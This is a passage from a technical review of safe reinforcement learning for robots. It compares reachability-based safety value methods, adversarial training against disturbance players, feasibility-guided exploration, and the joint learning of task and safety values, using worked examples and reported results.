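The contraction factor γ depends on the length of the step. At the paper's discount rate of 1 per second, γ is about 0.905 for steps of 0.1 seconds and would be about 0.951 for steps half as long. Shorter steps follow the motion more closely but need more rounds of backups.

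The drawback of keeping the sign exact is the flat region of zeros described earlier, since the values before a distant failure are barely below zero. At a discount rate of 1 per second, a failure five seconds away lowers the value below zero by only 0.7% of the failure's depth.

The experiments hardly test this weakness. In the first, a controller tries to push a point along a line to a target. The point can reach the target from any state, so the correct value is negative everywhere and there is no boundary to misplace. The second does test the boundary, using a car that moves at a constant 1 m/s, can only steer, and must avoid a disc. The car's state has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. The learned boundary lined up closely with an undiscounted grid solution, although the paper shows this only in plots and gives no error rate. But the car's tightest turn has a radius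 of 1 m and the disc's radius is 0.5 m, so any unavoidable collision happens within about a second, which leaves discounting little time to shrink the signal.

The training also used a known model of the system to simulate every available action from each sampled state and pick the best. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore call their method approximate dynamic programming and leave learning from an unknown environment to future work. They also leave open whether training converges with a neural network, since fitting the network after each backup can undo the contraction.

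### Adding up the time spent in failure

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, drop the minimum altogether. The paper is a revised version of *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026. Its *travel cost* h(s) is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and the value is the discounted sum:

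V(s) = h(s) + γ · max over a of V(s′)

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty for time spent in failure as the only reward. Existing reinforcement learning programs can therefore use it unchanged, and it is a contraction because the discount factor is less than one.

The sign is exact because the sum has no positive terms. The best total is zero if the agent can stay out of the failure set. Otherwise every possible total contains a negative term, which stays negative when multiplied by a positive discount. On the doomed path, with a penalty of 1 for each step in failure and γ = 0.9, the values are −6.6, −7.3, −8.1, −9 and −10, whereas the 2019 equation gave +0.25 in the first state.

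However, the number no longer measures the worst margin. A short, severe failure can have the same total as a long, mild one, and safe states again all have a value of zero. Solanki and colleagues call the zero level "numerically degenerate". In their test, which involved no learning, they could not draw the boundary from their own value function, so they drew it from the standard undiscounted value on the same grid and checked that the travel-cost values inside it were all negative.

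A second test compared a learned network with a grid solution for a point that must reach a disc in a two-dimensional state space. The largest error was 0.1006 and the mean error 0.0215. With the settings listed in the paper, the true values lie between −0.5 and 0, so the largest error is about a fifth of that range. An error of that size near the boundary could easily change the value's sign. But the target can be reached from every state, as in the first experiment with the reachability-preserving operator, so the comparison does not test how well the network finds a boundary. The only result reported for the runs with four and six dimensions is that the training losses went down, which does not show that the sets were right. The same group has since worked on formally certifying a learned travel-cost value.

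### Keeping only safe and unsafe

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, accept that the undiscounted equation has many solutions and ask which of them would be harmful. Their value b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. It satisfies

b(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

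For a parked car this reduces to b = b, so both labels fit, and the equation is still not a contraction.

When an exact solution is wrong, it can only be wrong by labelling a safe state unsafe, which is less dangerous than labelling a state safe when failure is unavoidable. If a solution labels some action safe in a state, the equation implies that the state is not a failure and that the action leads to a state that also has an action labelled safe. The agent can therefore keep choosing actions labelled safe and never fail.

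The equation also limits what a solution can wrongly exclude. If an action leads from a non-failure state into the region labelled safe, that action must be labelled safe too. Suppose a locked door separates two rooms, and a robot could start in either. A solution may label one whole room unsafe, but it cannot exclude a spot from which the robot can reach the part labelled safe.

The exception is the solution that labels every action in every state unsafe. It satisfies the equation but is useless. To rule it out, Castellano and colleagues give the network examples that they already know to be safe, such as states close to a stable operating point or recordings of a trusted controller. The algorithm then works as follows:

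1. Train a classifier on the known safe examples.
2. Run episodes in which the agent chooses at random among the actions currently labelled safe.
3. Use the binary equation to relabel every recorded transition, and add the unsafe ones to the training data.
4. Train until the classifier gets every label right, then recompute the labels with the updated classifier. Repeat until they no longer disagree, and collect more episodes.

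The argument that solutions never label a doomed state safe also applies to the undiscounted equation with numerical margins, whose false solutions are too low as well. Using only two labels makes the equation easier to satisfy exactly, because a network's rounded outputs can match every label in a dataset, while its unrounded outputs almost never equal a real-valued target.

The methods were tested on an inverted pendulum with two state dimensions and five possible torques, which failed if it fell past the horizontal. The known safe data was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. Over five random seeds, the binary method failed less often during training than the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = 0.9999. After training, its policy was safe in almost every episode while still choosing freely among many actions. The discounted version was fully safe only with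 a threshold well above zero, which left it fewer actions to choose from.

The guarantee holds for a function that satisfies the equation in every state, but the algorithm checks the equation only on recorded transitions. Elsewhere, the network can still label a state safe when failure is already unavoidable. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions, each with a single certain outcome.

### How the four methods compare

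| Method | Contraction | Boundary with exact computation | Data needed | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, and stronger as λ rises | Exact only as λ approaches 1, and only for the given policy | Multi-step recordings of that policy, with margins | Humanoid with 310 inputs in simulation; real humanoid |
| Reachability-preserving operator (El-Hajj and colleagues) | Yes, by a factor of γ | Exact | A model of the system and margins | 3 dimensions |
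| Travel cost (Solanki and colleagues) | Yes, by a factor of γ | Exact | Single simulated steps for each action, with a penalty inside the failure set | 2 dimensions against a grid; 6 with training losses only |
| Binary equation (Castellano and colleagues) | No | No doomed state labelled safe, but safe states may be missing | Single steps marked failed or not, plus known safe examples | 2 dimensions |

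Only λ-Reachability directly addresses the slow spread of warnings. The other three still pass warnings back one decision at a time, so a fall 50 decisions away takes as many rounds to register as it did in 2019.

The methods with an exact boundary also have the least evidence. In their papers, the learned results were checked only on systems with two or three dimensions, where a grid already gives the answer. On larger systems, the flat region of zeros could reduce accuracy more than the exact sign improves it. λ-Reachability is the only one of the four with experimental support on a system as large as a humanoid, and on the real robot it still classified between a fifth and a third of the doomed states as safe.

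## Training against an adversarial player

The safety values described so far assume that nothing works against the agent. Any disturbances were random, and those seldom hit a system's weak spot. For example, a walking robot might fall only after ten pushes in a row from the left. If each push is equally likely to come from either side, ten pushes have a 1 in 1,024 chance of toppling it. A program rewarded for each fall will learn to push from the left every time. Adversarial training adds such a program, called the *disturbance player*, and trains the controller against it.

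### The safety game

At each step the controller picks an action u, and the disturbance player picks an input d from a range the designer sets, such as forces of up to 50 newtons. Both affect the next state s′. The game is *zero-sum* because training adjusts the controller to raise the lowest future margin and the disturbance player to lower it.

The safety value is now the lowest margin that the controller can ensure whatever the disturbance player does. It satisfies the *Isaacs equation*, which carries the name of the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

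V(s) = min{ g(s), max over u of [ min over d of V(s′) ] }

On a grid, a program finds, for each action, the worst next state that any allowed disturbance could produce. It then chooses the action with the best worst case.

Suppose a disturbance, such as a downhill slope, can reduce the car's braking deceleration from 5 m/s² to as little as 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car's worst-case stopping distance rises from 10 m to 100/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m, and its safety value becomes d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall. If the car is 12 m from the wall at that speed, its safety value falls from +2 to −0.5, and under the worst disturbance it hits the wall at 2 m/s despite full braking.

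Discounting works as it did without an opponent:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over u of [ min over d of V(s′) ] }

Taking a minimum over disturbances cannot increase the largest difference between two estimates, so this backup is still a contraction by a factor of γ. It also has the same optimistic bias as before.

### Who moves second

Suppose the controller chooses u and the disturbance player chooses d, each either +1 or −1, and the value of the next state is u · d. If the disturbance player sees u before choosing, it picks the opposite sign and the value is −1. If the controller sees d first, it picks the same sign and the value is +1. The same state is therefore unsafe in one order of play and safe in the other. If both choose at once and at random, the average value is 0, but half of the games end in failure.

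The Isaacs equation above lets the disturbance player move second. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an informational advantage for the disturbance. The assumption is pessimistic, since wind does not react to a steering command, but it errs on the side of safety.

The order in which the players choose does not matter when their inputs add together and the time steps are very short. If the controller brakes at 5 m/s² and the disturbance takes away 1 m/s², the net braking is 4 m/s² whichever player chooses first. Many robot models have this additive form. In these models, the change in V over a very short step is the sum of one term that depends on u and another that depends on d, so each player can optimise its own term without knowing the other's choice.

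### Rewards and worst margins

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of adversarial training. A second agent, the adversary, interferes with the first during training so that the first learns to cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The adversary's reward is the negative of the first agent's, so the two play a zero-sum game.

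An adversary trained to minimise total reward doesn't necessarily learn to cause accidents. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for 100 steps. A steady headwind that halves its reward at every step would reduce the total by 50, while a single shove into a hazard would reduce it by 10. The adversary therefore learns to produce the headwind, and the robot never trains against the shove. If the payoff is instead the worst safety margin during the run, the shove is the better attack, because the headwind causes no failure.

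The two games become more similar if failure ends the episode, since a robot that falls then also loses all later reward. The same states are safe in both games if the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. But this reward doesn't measure how close the robot came to failing.

### ISAACS and its successors

In 2023, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac applied actor-critic learning to the worst-margin game with ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety). According to *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025), ISAACS trains the controller and the disturbance player jointly with soft actor-critic, which rewards policies for randomness so that they keep exploring. The original tests used a simulated race car with five state dimensions, few enough to compare the result with a grid solution.

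Oh and colleagues, a group that includes Nguyen and Fisac, built their 2026 training procedure on ISAACS. It works as follows:

1. The controller chooses u from the current state. The disturbance player sees both the state and u, and chooses d. The simulator returns the next state and its margin, and the program stores the result.
2. A single critic, Q(s, u, d), learns the safety value for both players. Its target is (1 − γ) · g(s′) + γ · min{ g(s′), Q(s′, u′, d′) }, where u′ and d′ are the current players' choices in the next state.
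3. The controller shifts toward actions that the critic rates higher.
4. The disturbance player shifts toward inputs that the critic rates lower. It learns faster than the controller, so that it stays close to the best attack on the controller's current behaviour.
5. After this joint training, the disturbance player trains further against saved controllers from several runs and stages of training. It then has an answer to many kinds of behaviour and not only to the final controller's.

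This version includes the saved controllers and faster learning for the disturbance player. Oh and colleagues do not present either feature as part of ISAACS.

They tested the method on a pendulum with two state dimensions and on a simulated four-legged robot with 36. For the pendulum, a plot shows that the learned safe set nearly matches the grid solution. They also numerically computed the worst disturbance for the finished controller, which ran behind a safety filter, and all 20 runs from near the edge of the learned safe set stayed safe. On the four-legged robot, the disturbance player could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons. A walking controller without protection stayed safe in only 8 of 50 trials, so the learned pushes were effective. But nobody can compute the worst disturbance exactly in 36 dimensions, so a stronger attack may exist.

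Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, use policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They prove that their scheme converges to the largest set of states that a controller can keep safe against every allowed disturbance, and they combine the scheme with learning a task. On classic control problems, their controllers had no violations under learned worst-case disturbances, while the other methods had many. The proof applies to the policy iteration scheme itself, but the experimental result depends on how good the learned adversary was.

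### Controllers and adversaries that go in circles

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy in a fixed environment. In adversarial training, each player is part of the other's environment, so an improvement in one can undo what the other has learned. For example, a robot might learn to lean left against pushes from the left. If the adversary then switches to pushing from the right, the robot might learn to lean right and forget how to handle pushes from the left.

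The payoff u · d shows the problem when each player can choose any number between −1 and 1. The solution is u = 0, because then no disturbance has any effect. Suppose both players take small gradient steps at the same time. The controller adds 0.1 · d to u, and the disturbance player subtracts 0.1 · u from d. The pair (u, d) then circles around zero, and its squared distance from zero grows by 1% per round until u or d reaches −1 or 1.

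A faster disturbance player can stop the circling. If it always finds its best reply before the controller moves, it chooses −1 when u is positive and +1 when u is negative. The payoff is then −|u|, and the controller's steps bring u back toward zero. Oh and colleagues' procedure uses unequal learning speeds for this reason. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that its own adversarial safety training converges locally, meaning that it reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The theorem does not guarantee that training starts close enough or that the equilibrium is good.

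Another remedy is to keep training against old attacks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the controller on the average of all the adversary's choices so far. On the u · d game, this controller settled at zero, while simultaneous gradient steps kept circling. The average of the circling steps also approached zero, but a robot normally runs the latest controller, not an average of earlier ones. The convergence proof assumes a suitably curved payoff and an adversary that always finds the exact worst case. The paper acknowledges that neural networks may satisfy neither assumption.

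Adversarial training can also distort the critic's estimates. Soft actor-critic usually trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that attacks drive the two estimates apart, which makes the target too pessimistic. For example, if one critic gives 10 and the other 6, the target uses 6. Their *critic consistency* term penalises the squared difference between the estimates, scaled by the typical size of the values. They also weaken the adversary when the agent is already close to falling, since a robot that is always on the ground learns little about walking.

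To test the trained agents, Wu and colleagues froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. On a simulated walking task, their agent scored 300 ± 47 over five random seeds, compared with 258 ± 50 for the 2017 method. On a hopping task, the scores were 190 ± 191 and 153 ± 112. The averages favour the new method, but the spreads overlap heavily. The effect of the consistency term is erratic. Compared with leaving the term out, weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 raised the average score on all four tasks, but a weight between them, 0.001, lowered it on all four.

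Their game uses summed rewards. For learning a safety value, weakening the adversary near a fall would be risky. The boundary of the safe set consists of states where the worst attack only just fails, so the critic needs training on full-strength attacks there.

### A weak adversary and false confidence

If the disturbance player fails to find an attack, the critic gets no training data on its consequences and rates the affected states as safe. The controller then does well in tests against the same player, so those tests don't reveal the problem.

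Teoh and colleagues measured this in a pursuit game between two simulated vehicles. Both move at 0.5 m/s and have the same maximum turning rate, and the pursuer wins if it comes within 0.36 m. The game has six state dimensions, so a grid solution was still possible. The table shows how much of the central part of the state space each method classified as unsafe, and how often the pursuer caught each method's evader from 100 starting states that the grid solution classified as barely safe. DeepReach is a network trained to satisfy the reachability differential equation, and MADR is Teoh and colleagues' extension of it.

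| Method | States judged unsafe | Caught by its own pursuer | Caught by the grid solution's pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 7.51% | 10% | 10% |
| MADR | 7.82% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 45% | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 32% | 60% |

The ISAACS evader appeared almost twice as safe against the pursuer it trained with as it was against the stronger pursuer. Its value function identified at most about a twentieth of the unsafe region. Teoh and colleagues report an overlap score of 0.928 between the ISAACS result and the grid solution. Their scores match the overlap of the safe regions, and by that measure a method that called every state safe would have scored 0.925.

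Teoh and colleagues trained the ISAACS baseline themselves, for the same number of iterations as their own method, MADR, and ISAACS's designers might have got better results from it. MADR also uses the system's equations of motion, while ISAACS needs only a simulator.

### Adversaries computed from the value function

MADR has no separate disturbance network to train. It assumes that the disturbance enters the equations of motion additively, so the slope of the value function shows which way each disturbance input should go. If pushing left lowers the safety value, the worst push is to the left at full strength. The adversary therefore changes as soon as the value network does. To create training examples, the algorithm does the following:

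1. Pick a random state and time.
2. Simulate 100 random control sequences, with the disturbance following the slope of the current value network.
3. Keep the sequence with the highest worst margin, try new variations of it, and repeat for ten rounds. The best margin found becomes the training value for that state.
4. Swap the roles. Search over disturbance sequences while the controller follows the slope, and keep the lowest margin.

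The network trains on both sets of examples and on the differential equation. In 100,000 simulated flights of a 13-dimensional quadrotor past a pillar in adversarial wind, MADR kept the quadrotor safe 98.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS.

However, an adversary derived from the value function inherits its errors. Where the network wrongly rates states as equally safe, the function's slope is close to zero and gives the adversary no useful direction. Even a correct value function can have this problem in a chase between equal vehicles, because the evader is safe in most states. Teoh and colleagues therefore gave their pursuer a second policy, which keeps it close to the evader whenever the slope is too small. In three-minute runs with two real drones, this policy raised the share of time in which the pursuer had caught the evader from 11.6% to 26.4%.

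*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* trains backward from a fixed final time and finds each player's move by testing the limits of its inputs. For each input, it simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, with the other inputs held fixed. It then picks the limit that leads to the higher value for a control input, or to the lower value for a disturbance input. A policy network that serves both players learns to copy these choices, which is a simpler problem than training the players against each other. The algorithm trains one block of time steps at a time and freezes it before training the block before it in time, so the targets stop changing.

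Always choosing a limit is a good approximation for additive systems with short time steps, but it can be wrong otherwise. In the u · d game, the best control is 0, which this method excludes. With no opponent, any error from this restriction makes the value too cautious. Restricting the disturbance player as well could make the value too optimistic, so the error could go in either direction.

In a benchmark where a quadrotor had to fly through a gate, ISAACS classified about 68% of states as safe, yet none of its simulated flights succeeded. The gradient-free method classified 3.7% as safe, and a statistical check confirmed nearly all of that region. Since this benchmark lists no disturbances, the result is better evidence about how the two methods learn values than about their adversaries.

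The tests with an opponent are smaller. In a four-dimensional game in which a car avoids a person, 206 of 20,000 starting states were classified as safe by the learned value but ended in a collision, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver that suffered from numerical errors. Each method controlled the person in its own test, so this comparison would not reveal a weak adversary. A ten-dimensional chase is more informative because it pitted different methods against each other. Learned pursuers caught an evader controlled by a standard planning algorithm in 88% of trials, while pursuers controlled by that algorithm caught it in 36%. The learned evader escaped the planning pursuers in all 50 trials.

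### Disturbances that are too strong or outside the range

The designer has to choose how strong the disturbance player may be. At 10 m/s, the braking car needs 12.5 m to stop if the disturbance can remove 1 m/s² of braking, and 50 m if it can remove 4. If it can remove all 5 m/s² of the car's braking, the car never stops. If it can push the car forward at 6 m/s², even a parked car eventually hits the wall, so no state is safe. Every controller then fails in the worst case, so a worst-case score that records only whether failure occurred is the same for all of them and cannot guide training.

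If the range of disturbances assumed in training is too small, the safety guarantee won't cover some of the disturbances the system meets in use. A car 13 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s has a safety value of +0.5 against a disturbance of 1 m/s². If an icy patch removes 1.5 m/s² of braking instead, the stopping distance is 100/7 ≈ 14.3 m, and the car crashes. Tests should therefore go beyond the training range. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains adversarial methods with forces of up to 2.5 in one setting and 5 in another, and tests them with forces of up to 6. The designer can also leave out a whole kind of disturbance. Training against pushes to the torso does not necessarily prepare a robot for a slippery floor or a delayed sensor reading.

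If the strength of the disturbance is an input to the value network, an engineer can choose it after training. The gradient-free method does this in a racing task, where the disturbances cause sideways drift and weaken the controls. On a small physical car, the team set the strength to 0.2, within the training range of 0 to 0.3, to cover delays and modelling errors. The car completed ten laps without a collision when using a safety filter with this value function, but crashed three times in its first lap without the filter.

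Another option is to model the opponent as stronger than it is. When Teoh and colleagues had a drone play against a human-controlled humanoid robot, they modelled the humanoid as if it could move like a quadrotor. The drone usually dodged the humanoid, but was still occasionally hit by its knee.

### Choosing hard starting conditions when some are impossible

An adversary can also act just once, by choosing the conditions before the episode begins. For a car that starts 8 m from the wall, these might be its speed v and maximum deceleration a, which is lower on ice. The car can stop in time only if v² ≤ 16a. With a = 5 m/s² it can stop from 8.9 m/s, but with a = 2 m/s² only from about 5.7 m/s. An unrestricted adversary picks high speed on ice, so the controller trains on crashes it cannot prevent.

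With the formula, a designer could exclude the impossible cases. Most systems have no such formula, and finding the possible cases is the problem that the safety value is supposed to solve. Training on uniformly random conditions, known as *domain randomisation*, avoids the impossible-adversary problem but gives little practice in rare, difficult cases that a good controller could survive.

So and colleagues' *Feasibility-Guided Exploration* learns which conditions are possible while it trains the controller. It relies on an asymmetry. If the system has no randomness, a single safe run proves that a condition is possible. A crash proves nothing, because a better controller might have avoided it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

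1. Run the controller on a mixture of conditions. Some are random, some are ones that no run has yet shown to be possible, and some are difficult ones from earlier rounds.
2. Add every condition that ended safely to a permanent list of possible conditions.
3. Train a classifier to recognise possible conditions, using examples from the list together with the latest results.
4. Use another classifier to predict where the current controller will fail. From the permanent list, pick the condition with the worst prediction and add it to a *rehearsal buffer*, the source of the difficult conditions in step 1.
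5. Update the controller with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a reward of −1 for failure.

The adversary in step 4 can choose only conditions that some earlier controller survived, so it cannot choose impossible ones. The rehearsal buffer also keeps the adversary's old choices in training, which is the remedy described above for circling.

Mixing the two kinds of examples in step 3 helps keep the classifier from treating possible conditions as impossible. An impossible condition never produces a safe run, so an ideal classifier gives it a probability of 0. If the current controller always crashes under a condition on the permanent list, the classifier still gives that condition a probability of 0.5, provided the condition appears equally often in both sources and each source supplies half of the examples. A higher share of examples from the list raises this probability.

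Step 1 also includes conditions that the classifier rejects, because otherwise the list could not grow. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle the flat ground, about a third of all training runs started at the gap, and the robot eventually learned to recover there. A competing method that chose conditions by how much several value estimates disagreed never learned to recover there.

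So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of challenging conditions than the best existing method. They measured this in three steps:

1. They counted a condition as possible if any method kept the system safe there in any run, including reduced versions of their own method.
2. From these, they removed every condition that domain randomisation had solved with at least one random seed. The rest counted as hard.
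3. Each method's *coverage gain* was the share of the hard conditions that it solved.

Suppose some run solves 800 out of 1,000 conditions, and domain randomisation solves 700 of those, leaving 100 hard ones. If one method solves 90 of the hard conditions and another solves 35, their coverage gains are 90% and 35%. But if both also solve the 700 easier conditions, their safety rates over all 800 differ by about 7 percentage points. The reported gain therefore measures improvement on rare, difficult cases, where a safety method needs it, and doesn't mean that all failures were halved.

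The measure also favours whichever method finds the most new conditions. It leaves out any condition that no method solved, even if a perfect controller could survive it. In most tasks, Feasibility-Guided Exploration solved nearly all the conditions that only one method solved, so its successes largely determined what counted as possible. A score near 100% means the other methods found little that it missed, but it may still have missed part of the safe set. The comparison used three random seeds per method.

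The same experiments included a version of the 2017 adversarial method that chose only the starting conditions. It had the second-best coverage gain in three of five environments, but it also lost the most easy cases, those that domain randomisation could solve. When So and colleagues removed the rehearsal buffer from their own method, it also lost more of the easy cases and its training became unstable. The method lost much of its coverage when they removed the search among rejected conditions.

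The method requires a deterministic environment. If a random gust of wind can decide the outcome, one safe run may have been luck, and the permanent list would start to include conditions that no controller can reliably survive.

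## Learning the task and the safety value together

A policy that only maximises the safety value never completes its task. If a car's safety margin is its distance from a wall, for example, the policy will always keep the car away from the wall, even when its destination is a parking space in front of that wall. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent needs to take the safest action only at the boundary of the safe set. Elsewhere in the set, it has several safe actions and should choose between them based on the task.

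A simple approach is to learn the task value and the safety value separately, then take the action with the highest task value among those that the safety value allows. If the safety value is exact, the agent stays safe, but it may still choose badly. The task value is learned as if the agent will be free to do anything later, so it includes rewards that the agent could collect only by failing. If there is a large reward behind the wall, the agent heads for the wall and stops just short of it, although a smaller reward in the other direction may be the best it can get safely. To rank the safe actions correctly, the agent has to learn the task value under the safety constraint.

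### A constraint and a multiplier for every state

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2022) learns the task and the safety value together. It replaces the limit on average cost with a separate requirement for each starting state s in the safe set, V^π(s) ≥ 0, where V^π is the safety value of the policy π that the agent is learning, not of the best possible policy.

If the starting states cover the whole safe set, a policy that meets every requirement stays safe from every state where safety is possible. No policy can meet the requirement from a starting state outside the safe set, so the agent ignores reward there and maximizes V^π.

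The algorithm doesn't know in advance which states are which. It gives every state its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network supplies, and scores the policy by

V_r(s) + λ(s) · V^π(s)

averaged over starting states. The policy changes to raise this score and the multipliers change to lower it. Where V^π(s) is negative, λ(s) grows, and where V^π(s) is positive, λ(s) shrinks toward zero and leaves the policy free to pursue reward.

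The car that is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a best possible safety value of −2. If braking gently lowered this to −2.5 but earned 5 more units of reward, full braking would score better once λ exceeded 10, since 10 × 0.5 = 5. But even full braking leaves the safety value negative, so λ keeps growing after the car has learned to brake fully. It would go to infinity in every state where no safe policy exists. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the multipliers at a large number, and prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap rises.

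The parts of the algorithm learn at three speeds. The two value networks learn fastest, so that their estimates match the current policy. The policy learns more slowly, and the multipliers learn slowest, so that a penalty grows only if the policy has had time to adapt to the current penalty and still violates the constraint. In the quadrotor experiment below, the multipliers started with a learning rate about 170 times lower than that of the value networks. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, though not necessarily the best one overall, if there are finitely many states and actions and the ratios between the learning speeds keep growing.

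Their main experiment used a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It had to follow a circle spanning heights 0 to 2 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5, so it could not follow the whole circle safely. Over five runs, the method learned to trace the permitted part closely without violations. A method with a hand-designed barrier condition also avoided violations, but it only moved back and forth horizontally. Two other methods, one with a multiplier on average cost and one with a fixed penalty in the reward, tracked the circle better by leaving the permitted band.

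The method had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set instead of staying well inside it. Later results also suggest that the multipliers do not always grow fast enough to prevent violations. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) re-ran the method on a simulated half-cheetah rewarded for running but required to stay under a speed limit. Two of the five seeds broke the limit at almost every step. The average reward was 5,014, nearly twice that of the other methods in the comparison, with an average of 392 violating steps per episode. Li and colleagues do not trace the cause, but a penalty that grows too slowly to outweigh the reward would produce this pattern.

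### Capping the reward with the safety value

The *joint Bellman operator*, which Rao and colleagues published in October 2026, has no multiplier. It puts the task and the safety value into a single backup. Without disturbances, this is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{ r, K · g(s) } + γ · min{ r + V_Q(s′), K · Q_safe(s, a) }

Here V_Q(s′) is the highest joint value available in the next state, and Q_safe(s, a) is the safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy. The constant K converts margins, which might be in metres, to the reward scale. The full version also includes a disturbance player that tries to lower the joint value.

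If both caps are above the rewards, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, r + γ · V_Q(s′). If the current policy would fail after action a, Q_safe and the second term are both negative, however much reward the action would bring. Rewards must be zero or more so that a safe action never gets as low a value as an unsafe one.

The table shows three actions that each earn a reward of 1 now, with γ = 0.99.

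| Action | Joint value of next state | Safety value | Value without caps | Joint value, K = 100 | Joint value, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 50 | −0.5 | 50.5 | −49.5 | −99.0 |
| Brake late | 40 | 0.3 | 40.6 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Brake early | 35 | 0.5 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

Without the caps, the agent would keep going and fail. With K = 200 it brakes late, which is the best safe choice. With K = 100 it brakes early, because the cap on braking late is only 100 × 0.3 = 30, less than the reward braking late would bring. A small K therefore makes the agent too cautious here, though still safe.

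The joint value and the safety value depend on each other, because the joint value determines the policy, the policy determines its safety value, and that safety value caps the joint value. The backup for each value is a contraction when the other is held fixed. The combined backup might not be, because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the policy to a different action and make the policy's safety value jump.

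Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value. In their theory, the ratio of the safety value's step size to the joint value's grows without limit, so the safety value has time to settle before the policy changes noticeably. If two actions are tied, the policy may keep switching between them and the safety value may never settle. The proof handles this case by averaging over the safety values that can occur.

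### What the convergence theorems assume

The theorems cover systems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. They also assume that learning starts near a *safe configuration*, a set of joint values with two properties. In every state of the safe set, each action that keeps the agent in the set against all disturbances has a value of at least zero. Every other action has a value of −κ or less against some disturbance, where κ is a positive number. If the starting values are less than κ/2 from such a configuration, this distance shrinks exponentially and the policy stays safe.

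This is a strong assumption, because values that close already rank every safe action above every unsafe one. The theorem shows that learning preserves a policy that is already safe, not that an agent with random initial values will find one. Rao and colleagues also have to assume that the learned safety value is clearly negative for actions that can leave the safe set, because their other assumptions place no limits on the values outside it.

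For the policy to earn the highest reward that any safe policy can, K must also be large enough that the caps never affect a safe action. A sufficient value is

K* = (2 − γ) · R_max / ((1 − γ) · δ)

where R_max is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that occurs in the safe set under the safe policies considered. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, K* is 10,100. If δ is zero, no finite K is sufficient. This happens even in the car example, because a car standing still with its bumper against the wall is in the safe set and has a safety value of exactly zero. Rao and colleagues prove that the loss of reward vanishes as K grows in some cases with δ = 0, but they require a policy that keeps a positive margin throughout the safe set, which is impossible for a car that starts against the wall.

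In an exact test on a small system, learning both values together was better than combining them afterward only at the largest K. A point with position x and a controllable acceleration had to stay within |x| < 1, while the reward encouraged it to move toward x = 1.2. The system had 60,379 states and nine actions, few enough for Rao and colleagues to compute every value in a table. The simple approach from the start of this section, which picks the best allowed action by a separately computed task value, earned 0.30 less discounted reward on average than the best safe policy. The joint operator matched the best safe policy at K = 20,000, but earned 0.54 less at K = 10,000 and 5.6 less at K = 1,000. None of these policies violated the constraint.

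### JointSAC against an adversary

Rao and colleagues built JointSAC to apply the operator to larger systems. It replaces the tables with neural networks and trains a disturbance player as ISAACS does. The joint critic learns at half the speed of the safety critic, a much smaller difference than the theory requires. K is between 200 and 1,200.

The tests used 11 simulated environments in which the adversary pushes the robot's torso. In three of them the robot must stay upright, and in the other eight it must also keep to a speed limit. The comparison included three methods that constrain average cost, where each violating step has a cost of 1. Each of these was also trained against an adversary. The comparison also included a run-time filter that overrides a separately trained task policy near the boundary. Every method had five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed.

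The table gives mean reward, with mean cost in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian combine standard reinforcement learning algorithms with a multiplier on average cost.

| Environment | JointSAC | Run-time filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
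| Ant with speed limit, v0 | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit, v0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit, v1 | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |

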